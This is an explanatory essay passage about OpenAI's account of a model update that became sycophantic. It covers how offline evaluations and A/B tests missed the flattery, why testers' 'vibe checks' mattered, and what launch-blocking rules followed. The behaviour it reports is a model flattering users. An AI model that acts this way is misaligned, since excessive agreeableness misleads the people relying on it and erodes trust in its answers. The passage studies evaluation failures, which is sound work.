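OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains why its review missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which test a model before release, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare the results, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no specific evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.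 Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks".

Users' liking for the new version was also an overall judgement, so the case does not simply set checklist items against overall judgements. A flattering reply may please its recipient, and the fault may become obvious only over many conversations. Testers who compare the model's general manner with that of the last version are more likely to notice it. The evaluation had no item for sycophancy under which to record the testers' unease, which was useful even though they had not named the fault.

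One case can't show how reliable such unease is. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. A sensible rule might be to delay a release when a tester has doubts until someone has looked for the cause.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that behavioural problems such as excessive agreeableness would be enough to block a launch, and that it would offer users opt-in trials. A specific test for agreeableness should catch the same fault if it recurs. The trials may matter more for faults that nobody has listed, provided that user reports can also block a launch.
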